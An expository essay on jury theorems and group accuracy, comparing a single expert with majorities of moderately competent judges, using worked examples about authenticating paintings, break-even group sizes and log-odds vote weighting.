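# One expert or many moderate judges: group accuracy, voting power and the case for decentralised judgement

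## The question and the model used to answer it

Researchers who study group accuracy examine how often a group reaches the correct decision, given how good its members are at judging and how it combines their votes. The best-known results are the jury theorems, which began in 1785 with the work of the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher. Political theorists use these theorems to argue about democracy, economists to think about committees, and computer scientists to combine programs that each sort cases into classes. Much of this work bears on whether to give a decision to a single very accurate judge or to a group of judges who are each only moderately accurate.

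Suppose a museum has two paintings, one an original and the other a copy, and must decide which is which. It could ask one expert who gets such pairs right 90% of the time, or a group whose members each get them right 60% of the time, only a little better than a coin toss. Whether the group can beat the expert depends on its size, on how the museum counts the votes, and above all on whether the members tend to go wrong on the same pairs. The same mathematics applies whether the judges are people, classifiers, language models or anything else that gives a verdict.

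### The basic model

*Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) brought together results from several disciplines, and its list of assumptions is a convenient statement of the model. In this model there are exactly two options, and one is correct, or at least better than the other. The correct answer exists before anyone votes and does not depend on how the vote goes.

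The prior odds are even, meaning that each painting is equally likely to be the original before anyone looks. This matters because if the left-hand painting were the original in 95 pairs out of 100, a visitor could beat the expert by always saying "left" without looking. Many versions of the model also assume that the two possible mistakes are equally bad, which is reasonable for a pair of paintings but much less so for a criminal trial.

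Each judge has a fixed competence *p*, the probability of picking the correct option. The expert has *p* = 0.9 and each member of the group has *p* = 0.6. A judge's edge is competence minus one half, so the expert's edge is 0.4 and each member's is 0.1. A judge with zero edge is as accurate as a coin flip, and one with a negative edge is less accurate.

A competence of 0.6 is an average over many cases, and a judge's accuracy can vary widely between them. A judge who is right about 70% of the ordinary pairs and 30% of the tricky ones has a competence of 0.6 if a quarter of the pairs are tricky. The basic model uses only the average and ignores the difference between ordinary and tricky pairs.

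Finally, the judges' votes are independent, and this assumption carries most of the weight.

### Independence

If three judges each have a 60% chance of reaching the correct verdict, independently of one another, the chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.432. A majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, slightly more often than any single judge.

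If the three judges instead share a single coin, which one of them tosses while the others read the result, each judge is still right 60% of the time. The majority is also right only 60% of the time, because all three always give the same verdict, so there are never correct votes to outvote a mistaken one.

Judges are independent, like the separate coins, if learning that one judge got a pair wrong gives no clue about whether another did. This requires more than keeping the judges apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it a tempting mistake to think that votes are independent whenever voters do not influence one another. Secret ballots and separate rooms prevent influence, but they do not remove common causes. If a forger has supplied the copy with a convincing false certificate, every judge who reads the certificate will lean the same wrong way. Judges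 who trained under the same teacher, or who look at the paintings in the same bad light, also tend to make the same mistakes. Such correlations are usually positive, so one judge's error makes another's more likely.

### Three ways to reach a decision

Under simple majority rule, each judge has one vote and the option with more votes wins. Most authors assume an odd number of judges to avoid ties. Under the expert rule, the most competent judge decides alone. Under a weighted majority rule, the votes carry different weights and the option with more total weight wins.

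In *Between the expert and majority rules*, Berend and Sapir treat the expert rule and simple majority rule as extreme cases of weighted majority rule. Giving everybody equal weight produces simple majority rule, and giving everybody except the best judge a weight of zero produces the expert rule. The choice between one expert and many moderate judges is then a choice of weights, with many intermediate options.

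In an example from Grofman and colleagues, weighted voting is more accurate than either a single expert or simple majority rule. Their group has five members, two with a competence of 0.9 and three with 0.6. If one of the two best judges decides alone, the decision is right 90% of the time. Simple majority rule does slightly worse, at 87.7%, because the three weaker judges can outvote the two stronger ones. If each strong judge instead has a weight of 3 and each weak one a weight of 1, the strong judges win by at least 6 to 3 whenever they agree, and they agree on the correct option 81% of the time. The weak judges decide the result only when the strong ones disagree, which happens in 18% of cases, and their majority is then right 64.8% of the time. The group's overall accuracy is therefore 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.648, or 92.7%.

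Many different sets of weights lead to exactly the same decisions. With weights of 5, 4 and 3, for example, any two of the three judges can outvote the third, so the rule is equivalent to simple majority rule. Berend and Sapir report how many distinct weighted rules there are when the judges are ranked by competence. For three judges there are only two, following the best judge or using simple majority rule. For five judges there are seven, and for nine there are 172,958.

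The example with 5, 4 and 3 also shows why a judge's weight is a poor guide to the judge's influence. A better guide is based on the pivotal vote. A judge is pivotal when, given the others' votes, that judge's vote decides the outcome. In a jury of nine under simple majority rule, a juror is pivotal when the other eight split four to four. Under the expert rule, the expert is always pivotal and the others never are. In the weighted group of five, a weak judge is pivotal only when the two strong judges disagree with each other and so do the other two weak judges.

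Thinking about pivotal votes can lead people to vote against their own judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a juror on a nine-member jury who believes that the defendant is guilty but reasons that his vote matters only if the others are split four to four. In that case four competent colleagues believe in innocence, so he concludes that innocence is likelier than he thought and that he should vote to acquit. If all nine jurors reasoned this way, they would unanimously acquit a defendant they all thought guilty. The reasoning assumes that the other jurors are voting sincerely, so it fails once everybody adopts it. The basic model avoids the problem by having each judge vote for the option that he or she thinks correct.

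### What the model leaves out

The model's most serious omission is shared evidence. Jurors hear the same witnesses and doctors read the same test results, so a misleading witness or a faulty test can cause all of them to err together. Adding a juror adds another interpretation of the evidence, but no new evidence.

The model also leaves out discussion. Judges who talk to each other pool their sources, which makes their votes more alike, but they also learn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussion should usually make judges more competent, although it can also spread misleading evidence or lead a group to follow a bad opinion leader.

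The model also leaves out how judges become competent. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different*, let competence grow with time. In their simplest case, a judge starts with a 0.5 chance of being right and improves at a steady rate, and a fixed amount of time either goes to one judge or is split equally among three. If all of them learn at the same rate, the single judge beats the majority of the three until there is enough time for everyone to become perfect. When time is short, the three do better only if each learns more than twice as fast as the single judge, perhaps by teaching one another. Anyone who has to train or pay the judges therefore faces a different problem from the one in the basic model, which takes the group members' 60% competence as given.

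The restriction to two options is less damaging. Grofman and colleagues point out that many procedures for choosing among several options consist of a series of choices between two. Other theorems cover the case where everyone votes at once on a longer list and the option with the most votes wins. In that case, a judge with a competence below one half can still be useful. With three options, someone who picks the correct one 40% of the time and each wrong one 30% of the time is still more likely to pick it than either of the others.

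Group accuracy has no meaning for questions without a correct answer, which may include matters of taste. Elections are a harder case because it is often unclear whether voters are supposed to judge who would best serve the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences. The model can apply to either question, but someone has to decide which one the voters are answering.

### From Aristotle to classifiers

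The idea that many ordinary people may judge better than a few excellent ones is at least as old as Aristotle's *Politics*. In the Internet Classics Archive's translation, Aristotle compares the many to a feast to which many people contribute, which is better than a dinner one person pays for. He says the many are also better judges of music and poetry, because different people understand different parts and together they understand the whole. Aristotle was not sure how far this went. He thought the argument could not hold for every body of people, because then it would hold for animals too. He also took the case for experts seriously, asking whether physicians should answer to anyone but other physicians. Part of his reply was that the maker is not always the best judge of the product. The person who lives in a house may know more about it than the builder, and the guest may judge a feast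 better than the cook.

This passage is often cited as a forerunner of the jury theorems, but the comparison is only partly right. As Arrhenius and Markström observe, Aristotle's many do well because they differ from one another, each grasping a different part of the work. In the basic theorem, everyone is equally competent, and variety matters only for keeping their errors independent. Scholars also disagree about which multitude Aristotle meant. Hatzistavrou (2021), in *Aristotle on the Authority of the Many*, argues that Aristotle had in mind something like the citizen soldiers who rule in one particular kind of constitution, and that their collective strength came from adding up individual judgements, without the need for public debate. On that reading, Aristotle is closer to the voting model than to the defenders of deliberation who cite him.

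Condorcet gave the question its mathematical form in his *Essai* of 1785 on the probability of majority decisions, though voting theory takes up only a small part of the book, according to Barnett in *The French Connection*. The *Essai* contains the theorem that a majority of independent judges, each more likely to be right than wrong, becomes more reliable as their number grows. The theorem assumes that competence stays the same as the group grows, but Condorcet doubted that this would hold in real assemblies. In a passage reproduced in *Condorcet, la démocratie et les lumières*, he warns that a very large assembly cannot consist of very enlightened people.

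The mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson studied the accuracy of juries in 1837, but the subject then received little attention for over a century. The economist Duncan Black rediscovered Condorcet's work in 1958 but rejected the idea that an election has a correct result. The philosopher John Rawls doubted that votes could be independent enough for the theorem to apply. Interest revived in the 1970s, and researchers began to ask what to do with judges of unequal ability as well as how many judges to have. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, looked for the best rule for people who share a goal but differ in their ability to see how to reach it. One of their examples is a firm run by the heads of its production, marketing and personnel departments.

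Engineers had found some of these results first. In 1956 Edward Moore and Claude Shannon worked out how to build reliable circuits from unreliable relays, which is Condorcet's problem with relays in place of jurors. Grofman and colleagues learned from the statistician Thomas Cover that work on digital systems and pattern recognition, including a 1961 Stanford dissertation, already contained proofs of the theorem on the best voting weights. So when computer scientists began to combine classifiers into ensembles, groups of programs that vote on how to label each case, they were using mathematics that came partly from earlier work in engineering and computing.

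Georgiou (2015), in *Collective decision efficiency and optimal voting mechanisms*, treats an ensemble as a committee of this kind and applies an argument about voting power, drawn largely from Berg (1997), *Indirect voting systems*. A judge's voting power is, roughly, the chance of casting the deciding vote, and power is spread most widely when all votes count equally. According to Georgiou, a wide spread of power goes with high group accuracy, and this is "perhaps a sufficient justification" for preferring many independent judges of moderate competence to one very good expert. The argument is attractive partly because it doesn't specify the expert's competence or the number of judges. But if three judges with equal votes are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 64.8% of the time, and the museum would do far better with the judge who is right 90% of the time.

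## How a majority of moderate judges overtakes an expert

With three members, the museum's group is right 64.8% of the time, compared with 90% for the expert. With 41 members, it is right 90.3% of the time, if every member still has a competence of 0.6 and judges independently. Condorcet's theorem explains why the extra judges help, and a short calculation gives roughly how many are needed to match a given expert.

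### Condorcet's theorem

Take an odd number *n* of independent judges, all with competence *p*, who decide by simple majority rule. The probability that exactly *k* of them are right is C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* judges out of *n*. The group is right when more than half of its members are, so its accuracy is the sum of these probabilities over every possible majority:

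P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

According to the theorem, if *p* lies between one half and 1, this sum rises each time two judges join and approaches 1 as the group grows. The sum stays at one half if *p* is exactly one half, and falls towards 0 if *p* is below one half.

A majority's accuracy approaches 1 as the group grows because of the law of large numbers. When each judge has a 60% chance of being right, about 60% of a large group will vote correctly, and the group needs only a little over 50%. The share of correct votes varies from case to case, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). That is 7.7 percentage points for 41 judges and 1.5 points for 1,001, while the margin between 60% and 50% stays at 10 points. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Shteingart, Marom and colleagues, 2020) proves the result with Chebyshev's inequality,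 which limits how often a quantity strays far from its mean. The paper's bound on the group's error rate is p(1 − p)/(p − ½)², divided by *n*. At a competence of 0.6 this is 24/n, or 59% for 41 judges. Their true error rate is 9.7%, so the bound is too loose for choosing the size of a committee, although it is enough for the proof.

Hardly anyone thinks that real groups become infallible as they grow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that conclusion untenable and suggests that philosophers might take a theorem that implies it as a reason to reject the theorem's premises. The independence premise is the most obvious one to doubt, because real judges share evidence and therefore errors. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that a larger group does better than a smaller one.

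### What two more judges change

Adding two judges to a group usually does not change its decision. If the existing members favour one painting by three votes or more, the two newcomers cannot overturn the result. They can do so only if the existing majority leads by one vote and both newcomers vote against it.

Suppose a group of three, each right with probability 0.6, adds two members who are equally accurate. The newcomers turn a wrong decision into a right one if only one of the original members is right (probability 0.288) and both newcomers are right (0.36). This raises the group's accuracy by 0.288 × 0.36, or about 0.104. They turn a right decision into a wrong one if exactly two of the original members are right (0.432) and both newcomers are wrong (0.16), which lowers it by 0.432 × 0.16, or about 0.069. The net gain is about 0.035, so the group's accuracy rises from 64.8% to 68.3%.

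Shteingart and colleagues give the general formula. If the group has n = 2m + 1 members, two more raise its accuracy by

C(2m + 1, m) × (p(1 − p))^(m + 1) × (2p − 1)

Only the last factor can be negative, so the change is positive when *p* is above one half and negative when it is below. The ratio of rescues to spoiled decisions is always *p* to 1 − *p*, so at a competence of 0.6 there are three rescues for every two spoiled decisions, whatever the group's size. The chance of a one-vote margin shrinks as the group grows, so later additions help less. At the same competence, going from one judge to three adds 4.8 percentage points, and going from 39 to 41 adds about half a point.

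### The break-even size

To find how many judges match an expert, replace the binomial distribution with the normal curve that approximates it. The share of correct votes is then centred on *p*, and the group fails when the share drops below one half. The distance between the two, in standard deviations, is (p − ½)√n/√(p(1 − p)). Let *z* be the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the expert's accuracy on the normal curve: 0.84 for an expert at 0.8, 1.28 for one at 0.9 and 1.64 for one at 0.95. Setting the distance equal to *z* and solving for *n* gives

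n ≈ z² × p(1 − p)/(p − ½)²

For judges who are right 60% of the time and an expert who is right 90% of the time, the formula gives 1.64 × 24, or about 39 judges. The exact binomial sum gives a majority accuracy of 89.8% with 39 judges and 90.3% with 41, so the formula is two judges too low. The table lists the exact smallest odd number of independent judges whose majority is at least as accurate as the expert.

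| Competence of each judge | Expert at 0.8 | Expert at 0.9 | Expert at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 71 | 163 | 269 |
| 0.6 | 17 | 41 | 67 |
| 0.65 | 7 | 17 | 29 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 9 | 17 |

(The 17 in the bottom corner is a little harsh, since 15 judges at 0.7 reach 94.999%.)

The required group size depends much more on the judges' competence than on the expert's. Raising the expert from 0.9 to 0.95 increases the group by well under a factor of two in most rows. Lowering the judges from 0.6 to 0.55 halves their edge over 0.5 and multiplies the group by about four, because the formula squares that edge. At a competence of 0.51, about 4,100 judges would be needed to match the expert at 0.9.

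The same approximation gives the number of weaker judges equivalent to a group of stronger ones. Grofman and colleagues include a formula of this kind, which Grofman had named the Dummkopf-Witkopf theorem. By that formula, nine judges with an accuracy of 0.7 are equivalent to about 41 with an accuracy of 0.6. The exact group accuracies are 90.1% and 90.3%, so the museum could expect nearly the same results from either group or from the single expert.

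The museum would not be equally sure of every decision, though, because the 90.3% is an average over all the ways 41 judges might vote. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), or *A latent dimension* for short, gives the probability that the majority is right after a win by *d* votes as 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d). Only the margin counts, because opposing votes from equally competent judges cancel. In the paper's example, 14 judges at 0.7 are right 93.8% of the time overall but only 84.5% of the time after an 8–6 split. For the museum's 41 judges, a 21–20 majority is right 60% of the time, the same as a single judge. A five-vote margin raises this to 88%, still slightly below the expert, and a seven-vote margin raises it to 94%.

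### Judges who are usually wrong

When each judge's competence is below one half, adding judges makes the majority less accurate, because each added pair changes more decisions from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A judge with a competence of 0.4 is wrong as often as a judge at 0.6 is right, so the error rate of a group at 0.4 equals the success rate of a group of the same size at 0.6. Three judges at 0.4 reach the correct decision 35.2% of the time, and 41 of them do so 9.7% of the time.

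Miller (1994), in *Information, Individual Errors, and Collective Performance*, attributes worse-than-chance judgement to misleading cues, which make people consistently more likely to choose wrongly than rightly. Someone who knew nothing and guessed would still be right half the time. On the museum's tricky pairs, for example, each judge is right only 30% of the time, so the larger the group, the more likely the majority is to choose the copy.

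A judge who knew that his competence was below one half could vote for the other painting, but people tend to overestimate how often they are right.

### Judges of unequal competence

Real judges differ in competence, but for large groups their average competence can be used in place of *p*. Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989), in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, proved that if the average stays at a fixed level above one half, group accuracy approaches 1 as the group grows, however unevenly competence is spread among the members.

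In a small group, an average competence above one half does not guarantee that the majority is right more often than not. Grofman and colleagues give an example of three members with competences of 1, 0.28 and 0.28. The average is 0.52, but the majority is right only 48.2% of the time, because the perfect judge needs at least one other correct vote and the other two members are usually both wrong. With competences of 0.72, 0.72 and 0, the average is only 0.48, but the majority is right 51.8% of the time. According to Grofman and colleagues, an average above about 0.529 ensures that the majority is right more often than not.

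When the members' average competence is exactly one half, the accuracy of a large group can lie anywhere from about 0.39 to 0.61, depending on how competence is distributed among them. A group of 101 judges comes near the top of that range if 50 are always wrong and the other 51 each have a competence of 101/102. The group is right only when all 51 are right, which happens 60.5% of the time.

These oddities occur only when at least one member is right less than half the time. Feld and Grofman (1984), in *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members*, proved that if every member is right at least half the time, the majority is at least as accurate as the average member. They also proved that moving competence from a weaker member of such a group to a stronger one never makes the majority less accurate. With three judges at 0.7, the majority is right 78.4% of the time,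 compared with 78.8% for judges at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and 79.2% for judges at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. In a group of 25 where five know the answer and twenty toss coins, the average competence is 0.6 and the majority is right 86.8% of the time, compared with 84.6% when all 25 are at 0.6.

Arrhenius and Markström warn against reading this as a benefit of diversity. An unequal group can have the same average competence as an equal one only if some of its members are better than that average, and the group's advantage comes from those members. They cite a theorem by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding on the best way to distribute a fixed total of competence. For three judges with an average of 0.7, the best distribution is 1, 1 and 0.1. The majority is then never wrong, because the first two judges are always right, and the third contributes nothing to the group's accuracy.

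The larger problem for the museum is that it could hire the best judge, so a group needs to beat that judge and not just its average member. The group with competences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 easily beats its average of 0.7 but falls well short of its best judge. With competences of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, the majority is right 82.6% of the time and beats its best judge. *Monotonicity in Condorcet Jury Theorem*, by Berend and Sapir, gives both examples.

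If the museum cannot tell which judges are better, the group has to be compared with a randomly chosen judge rather than the best one. *A nonasymptotic Condorcet jury theorem* (Ben-Yashar and Paroush, 2000) showed that when every member is right more than half the time, a randomly chosen subcommittee of three or any larger odd number is more accurate than a randomly chosen individual. Berend and Sapir extended this to show that larger random subcommittees beat smaller ones. In their example, three members are right 90% of the time and two are right 60% of the time. One member picked at random is right 78% of the time, three picked at random 88.6%, and all five 94.3%. But the three best members voting alone are right 97.2% of the time. So adding judges always helps if the museum picks at random, but a smaller group may do better if the museum knows who its best judges are.

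### When weaker newcomers help

The last example raises the question of how good two new members must be. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, in *Are Two Better than One?*, give a condition that is easiest to state in odds, meaning a judge's competence divided by one minus that competence. If all the judges are above one half, adding two members improves the majority whenever the product of the newcomers' odds is greater than the odds of the best existing member. (In logarithms, the newcomers' log-odds weights must add up to more than that member's.)

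If each member of a group has a 0.7 probability of being right, each member's odds are 2.33. Two newcomers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.65 have odds of 1.5 and 1.86. The product of their odds is 2.79, which exceeds 2.33, so adding them makes the group more accurate, whatever its size, even though both are less accurate than every existing member. In a group of three, accuracy rises from 78.4% to 79.6%. Two newcomers at 0.6 have a product of only 2.25, so adding them instead lowers the group's accuracy to 78.1%.

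The reason is again the one-vote margin. When a group of equally accurate judges decides by one vote, the other votes cancel, and the majority's lead is as strong as one judge's opinion. Two newcomers can overturn it only when they agree with each other, so adding them helps if two weaker judges in agreement are better evidence than one stronger judge. When the existing members differ in accuracy, the lead is at most as strong as the best member's vote, so this condition, applied to the best member, is sufficient but not always necessary.

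The condition implies that if a court has only senior and junior judges, each more likely than not to be right, adding one of each improves its accuracy whatever the existing mix. This is because the new senior judge alone equals the best existing member, and the junior judge adds a little more.

An expert who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9, so adding two colleagues improves on the expert alone only if the product of their odds is more than 9. Two colleagues at 0.75 just break even, while one at 0.7 and one at 0.8 raise accuracy slightly, to 90.2%. If the museum instead gives its expert two colleagues at 0.6 and an equal vote, accuracy drops from 90% to 79.2%. Adding two more colleagues at 0.6 lowers it to 78.6%. Accuracy then rises as more such colleagues join, but it does not exceed 90% until the group has 33 members. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes the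 general pattern, in which adding much less competent voters can at first lower average ability by enough to outweigh the benefit of numbers.

Competence may also fall steadily as a group grows, as Condorcet feared for large assemblies. Karotkin and Paroush, in *Optimum committee size*, treat this as a trade-off between quality and quantity and offer an algorithm for finding the best size. In *When is Condorcet's Jury Theorem valid?*, Berend and Paroush (1998) show how fast competence can fall before adding independent judges stops helping. Except in groups where most members are infallible, accuracy approaches 1 exactly when the expected number of correct votes exceeds half the group by a number of standard deviations that grows without limit. The judges' average probability of being correct can therefore fall towards one half, as long as its margin above one half shrinks more slowly than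 1/√n, where n is the size of the group. If the margin equals 1/√n, accuracy settles at about 97.7% as the group grows.

### Competences drawn at random

All of this assumes that somebody knows roughly how competent the judges are. *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Romaniega Sancho, 2021) examines the case where nobody does. It models an infinite sequence of judges whose competences are drawn independently from essentially the same distribution between 0 and 1, and considers how likely such a sequence is to make majority accuracy approach 1 as more judges are added.

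As the group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 1 with probability 1 if the distribution of the judges' individual accuracy has a mean above one half. If the mean is exactly one half, the probability that the majority's accuracy approaches 1 is 0. If the mean is below one half, the majority becomes almost certain to choose the wrong option.

The mean matters so much because a judge whose competence is drawn from a distribution with a mean of 0.6 is right with probability 0.6 before the draw is known, independently of the other judges. Averaged over all possible draws, the majority of 41 such judges is right 90.3% of the time, the same as if each had a competence of 0.6. With a mean of 0.5, the average stays at 50% for any number of judges.

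The result for a mean of exactly one half still needs proof, because some sequences have an average competence that tends to one half and majorities that become infallible. Random draws almost never produce such a sequence. The judges' positive and negative edges largely cancel, and what remains grows only in proportion to √n, as fast as the random variation in the votes. Berend and Paroush's condition requires the majority's lead to outgrow that variation, so it fails. Including judges who are always right makes no difference if the mean stays at one half. For example, if a third of the judges were always right and the rest were right only a quarter of the time, the theorem's conclusion would still fail.

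Romaniega Sancho argues that, without evidence about the judges, it is reasonable to start from a distribution that favours neither competence nor incompetence, and so people should not invoke the theorem until they have evidence of competence. The advice is sound, but the probability of zero is weaker evidence against the theorem than it seems, because it depends on the mean competence being 0.5 and on drawing each judge's competence separately. With a mean of 0.501, the probability would be one. Romaniega Sancho also points out that if all the judges share a single unknown competence, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the theorem's conclusion holds with probability one half.

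If the judges' mean competence is 0.501, the majority is certain to overtake the expert eventually, but it would need about 410,000 judges. Before choosing the group, the museum would therefore have to test its judges on pairs whose answers it already knows, to find out how far above one half their competence is.

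## Weighting votes by competence, and when one judge should decide alone

Suppose the museum has run that test and knows that its expert is right 90% of the time and its other judges 60% of the time. It can ask all of them and give more weight to the expert's vote. If the judges are independent, a short formula gives the best weights and shows when the museum should rely on the expert alone.

### From votes to odds

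Before anyone votes, the odds that the left-hand painting is the original are 1 to 1. Suppose the expert votes for it. The chance of that vote is 0.9 if the left-hand painting is the original and 0.1 if it is the copy. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, the museum should multiply the odds by 0.9/0.1, which makes them 9 to 1. If a judge with a competence of 0.6 then votes for the right-hand painting, the museum should divide the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

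The museum can treat the votes one at a time like this only because the judges are independent. If the expert votes for the left-hand painting and two judges who are each correct with probability 0.6 vote for the right-hand one, the odds that the left-hand painting is the original are 9/(1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each judge's weight is the natural logarithm of the odds that the judge is right:

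w = ln(p/(1 − p))

The best rule is to choose the option with the larger total weight. The expert has a weight of 2.197, and a judge with a competence of 0.6 has a weight of 0.405. In the example, the left-hand painting has a total of 2.197 and the right-hand one 0.811, so the group should choose the left-hand painting. The totals differ by 1.386, the logarithm of 4.

To see why no other rule does better, suppose the expert votes for the left-hand painting and six judges at 0.6 all vote for the right-hand one. Either the expert is correct and the six are wrong, with probability 0.9 × 0.4⁶, or 0.0037, or the expert is wrong and the six are correct, with probability 0.1 × 0.6⁶, or 0.0047. The museum sees the same votes in both cases, so whichever painting it picks, it will be right in one case and wrong in the other. Log-odds weighting always picks the painting that is correct in the more likely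 case. Berend and Kontorovich (2015), in *A Finite Sample Analysis of the Naive Bayes Classifier*, prove the result by pairing every pattern of correct and wrong votes with its mirror image. The lowest error rate any rule can reach is the sum of the smaller probabilities from each pair.

Economists usually credit the theorem to Nitzan and Paroush, who published it in 1982 in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*. Lloyd Shapley had proved it independently in 1979, and *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) includes the theorem and credits his proof. Berend and Kontorovich trace its roots to Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson's 1933 work on hypothesis testing. In machine learning the rule is called naive Bayes, "naive" because it assumes independence.

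Under the formula, a judge who tosses a coin has a weight of zero. A judge with a competence of 0.4 has a weight of −0.405, so the museum should count that judge's vote for the other painting.

### Uneven odds, uneven stakes and uneven judges

The weights so far assume that each option is equally likely at the start and that both mistakes are equally bad. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, dropped both assumptions and found that the judges' weights stay the same. The decision-maker only has to add to one side the logarithm of the prior odds and the logarithm of the ratio between the stakes of the two mistakes.

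If the left-hand painting is the original in 95 pairs out of 100, the prior odds are 19 to 1 and the constant is 2.944. This is more than the expert's weight, so the museum should choose the left-hand painting even if the expert votes for the other one. The expert and two judges at 0.6 have a combined weight of 3.008, just enough to change the decision.

A court might regard convicting an innocent person as ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. That adds ln 10, or 2.303, to the weight for acquittal. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand and each juror has a competence of 0.6, the jury should convict only with a lead of at least six votes, which on a jury of twelve means 9 to 3. A jury of five such jurors should never convict, because even their unanimous vote has a weight of only 2.027.

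Judges may also be better at recognising one option than the other. A doctor might correctly identify 95% of patients who have a disease but only 70% of those who do not. *Sharp bounds on aggregate expert error* (Kontorovich and Avital, 2024) uses a version of the rule in which the weight of a vote depends on which option it favours. This doctor's diagnosis of disease multiplies the odds of disease by 0.95/0.30, or about 3, while a finding that the patient is healthy multiplies the odds of health by 0.70/0.05, or 14.

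*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), a paper on combining the answers of language models, gives a similar formula for more than two options. If there are K options and a judge who errs is equally likely to pick any of the wrong ones, the judge's weight is ln((K − 1)p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the judge is right. With three options, a judge who is right 40% of the time has a positive weight, 0.288.

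### When the expert should decide alone

The expert rule is best if the expert's vote should stand even when everybody else is on the other side. For judges who are all better than chance, the condition given by Nitzan and Paroush is that the expert's weight must be greater than the sum of all the other weights:

w₁ > w₂ + w₃ + … + wₙ

The expert should decide alone when the expert's odds of being right exceed the product of everyone else's odds. Five judges at 0.6 have a total weight of 2.027, less than the expert's 2.197, so a museum with these six advisers should follow the expert's recommendation however the other five vote. A sixth judge at 0.6 raises the others' total to 2.433, and the museum should then overrule the expert if all six disagree with the expert.

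Adding the sixth judge raises accuracy only from 90% to 90.1%. All six oppose the expert in less than 1% of cases, and they are right in only 56% of those. The museum could therefore ignore the six with almost no loss of accuracy, but giving all seven an equal vote and following the simple majority would reduce accuracy to 79.3%.

Far fewer judges should be needed to overrule an expert than to replace one. The table compares the two numbers for an expert who is right with probability 0.9. The middle column gives the smallest group whose unanimous vote should prevail over the expert's, and the last column gives the group size at which a simple majority vote is as accurate as the expert.

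| Competence of each other judge | Judges needed to overrule the expert | Judges needed to replace the expert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 11 | 163 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 41 |
| 0.65 | 4 | 17 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 9 |

The gap exists because a group that replaces the expert has to be reliable in every case, including those where it splits almost evenly. A group that advises the expert can leave those cases to the expert and affect the decision only when its vote is lopsided.

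An example from Shapley and Grofman shows how a small change in one member's competence can change the best rule. In a group of three with competences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the weights are 0.201, 0.405 and 0.847. The first two add up to 0.606, so the third member should decide alone and the group is right 70% of the time. Simple majority rule would be right only 67.3% of the time. If the weakest member improves from 0.55 to 0.65, that member's weight rises to 0.619. Any two members now outweigh the third, which Ben-Yashar and Nitzan give as the condition for simple majority rule to beat the expert in a group of three. The majority is right 71.9% of the time. (Shapley and Grofman label their logarithms as natural but print base-10 values. The base makes no difference to any decision, since changing it multiplies every weight by the same number.)

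So one member's improvement takes the group from dictatorship to equal votes. The switch comes when that member's competence reaches about 0.609, where the two rules are equally accurate, so the group's accuracy does not jump. The member's progress has no effect on the group until then, after which each percentage point of individual improvement adds a little under half a point to the group's accuracy.

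Sometimes several judges should decide and the rest should have no say. Nitzan and Paroush show that the best rule ignores the weakest members whenever their combined weight is less than the narrowest margin the stronger members can produce. Three judges who are each right with probability 0.7 can split two to one, which leaves a margin of 0.847. Two more judges at 0.6 have a combined weight of 0.811, so they should never change the result. Adding them with equal votes would make the group slightly less accurate, but with log-odds weights its accuracy stays at 78.4%. In general, adding an independent judge whose accuracy the museum knows cannot make the best rule less accurate, because the museum can disregard the extra vote.

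### How often the extreme rules are best

*Range of Asymptotic Behaviour of the Optimality Probability* (Berend and Sapir, 2006) reproduces an early simulation by Nitzan and Paroush that drew each judge's competence at random, with every value between one half and 1 equally likely. With three judges, following the most competent one was the best rule in 67.5% of the groups, and simple majority rule was best in the other 32.5%. With five judges, the expert rule was best in 19.9% of the groups and simple majority rule in only 2.2%. In the remaining 78%, the best rule was between these two. The most common of these intermediate rules gave two votes to the best judge, one each to the next three and none to the weakest.

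Under most distributions researchers have tried, the expert rule and simple majority rule are each less likely to be best in larger groups. In one, the log-odds weights follow an exponential distribution, so small weights are common and large ones rare. The expert rule is then best with probability n/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 75% for three judges and 3.5% for nine. Over the same range, the probability for simple majority rule falls from 25% to about two in a million. But Berend and Sapir prove that for some distributions the expert rule becomes almost certain to be best as the group grows, because the top judge in a large group tends to have more weight than everyone else combined.

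Berend and Sapir warn that these figures can make the simple rules look worse than they are. Simple majority rule is not optimal if the museum should side with the minority in even one pattern of votes, however rare. In a committee of eleven, that pattern might be the six weakest members all opposing the five strongest. A rule that is not optimal may still lead to the right decision nearly as often as the best one. In the example of the expert with six advisers, following the expert alone is not optimal, but it lowers accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point.

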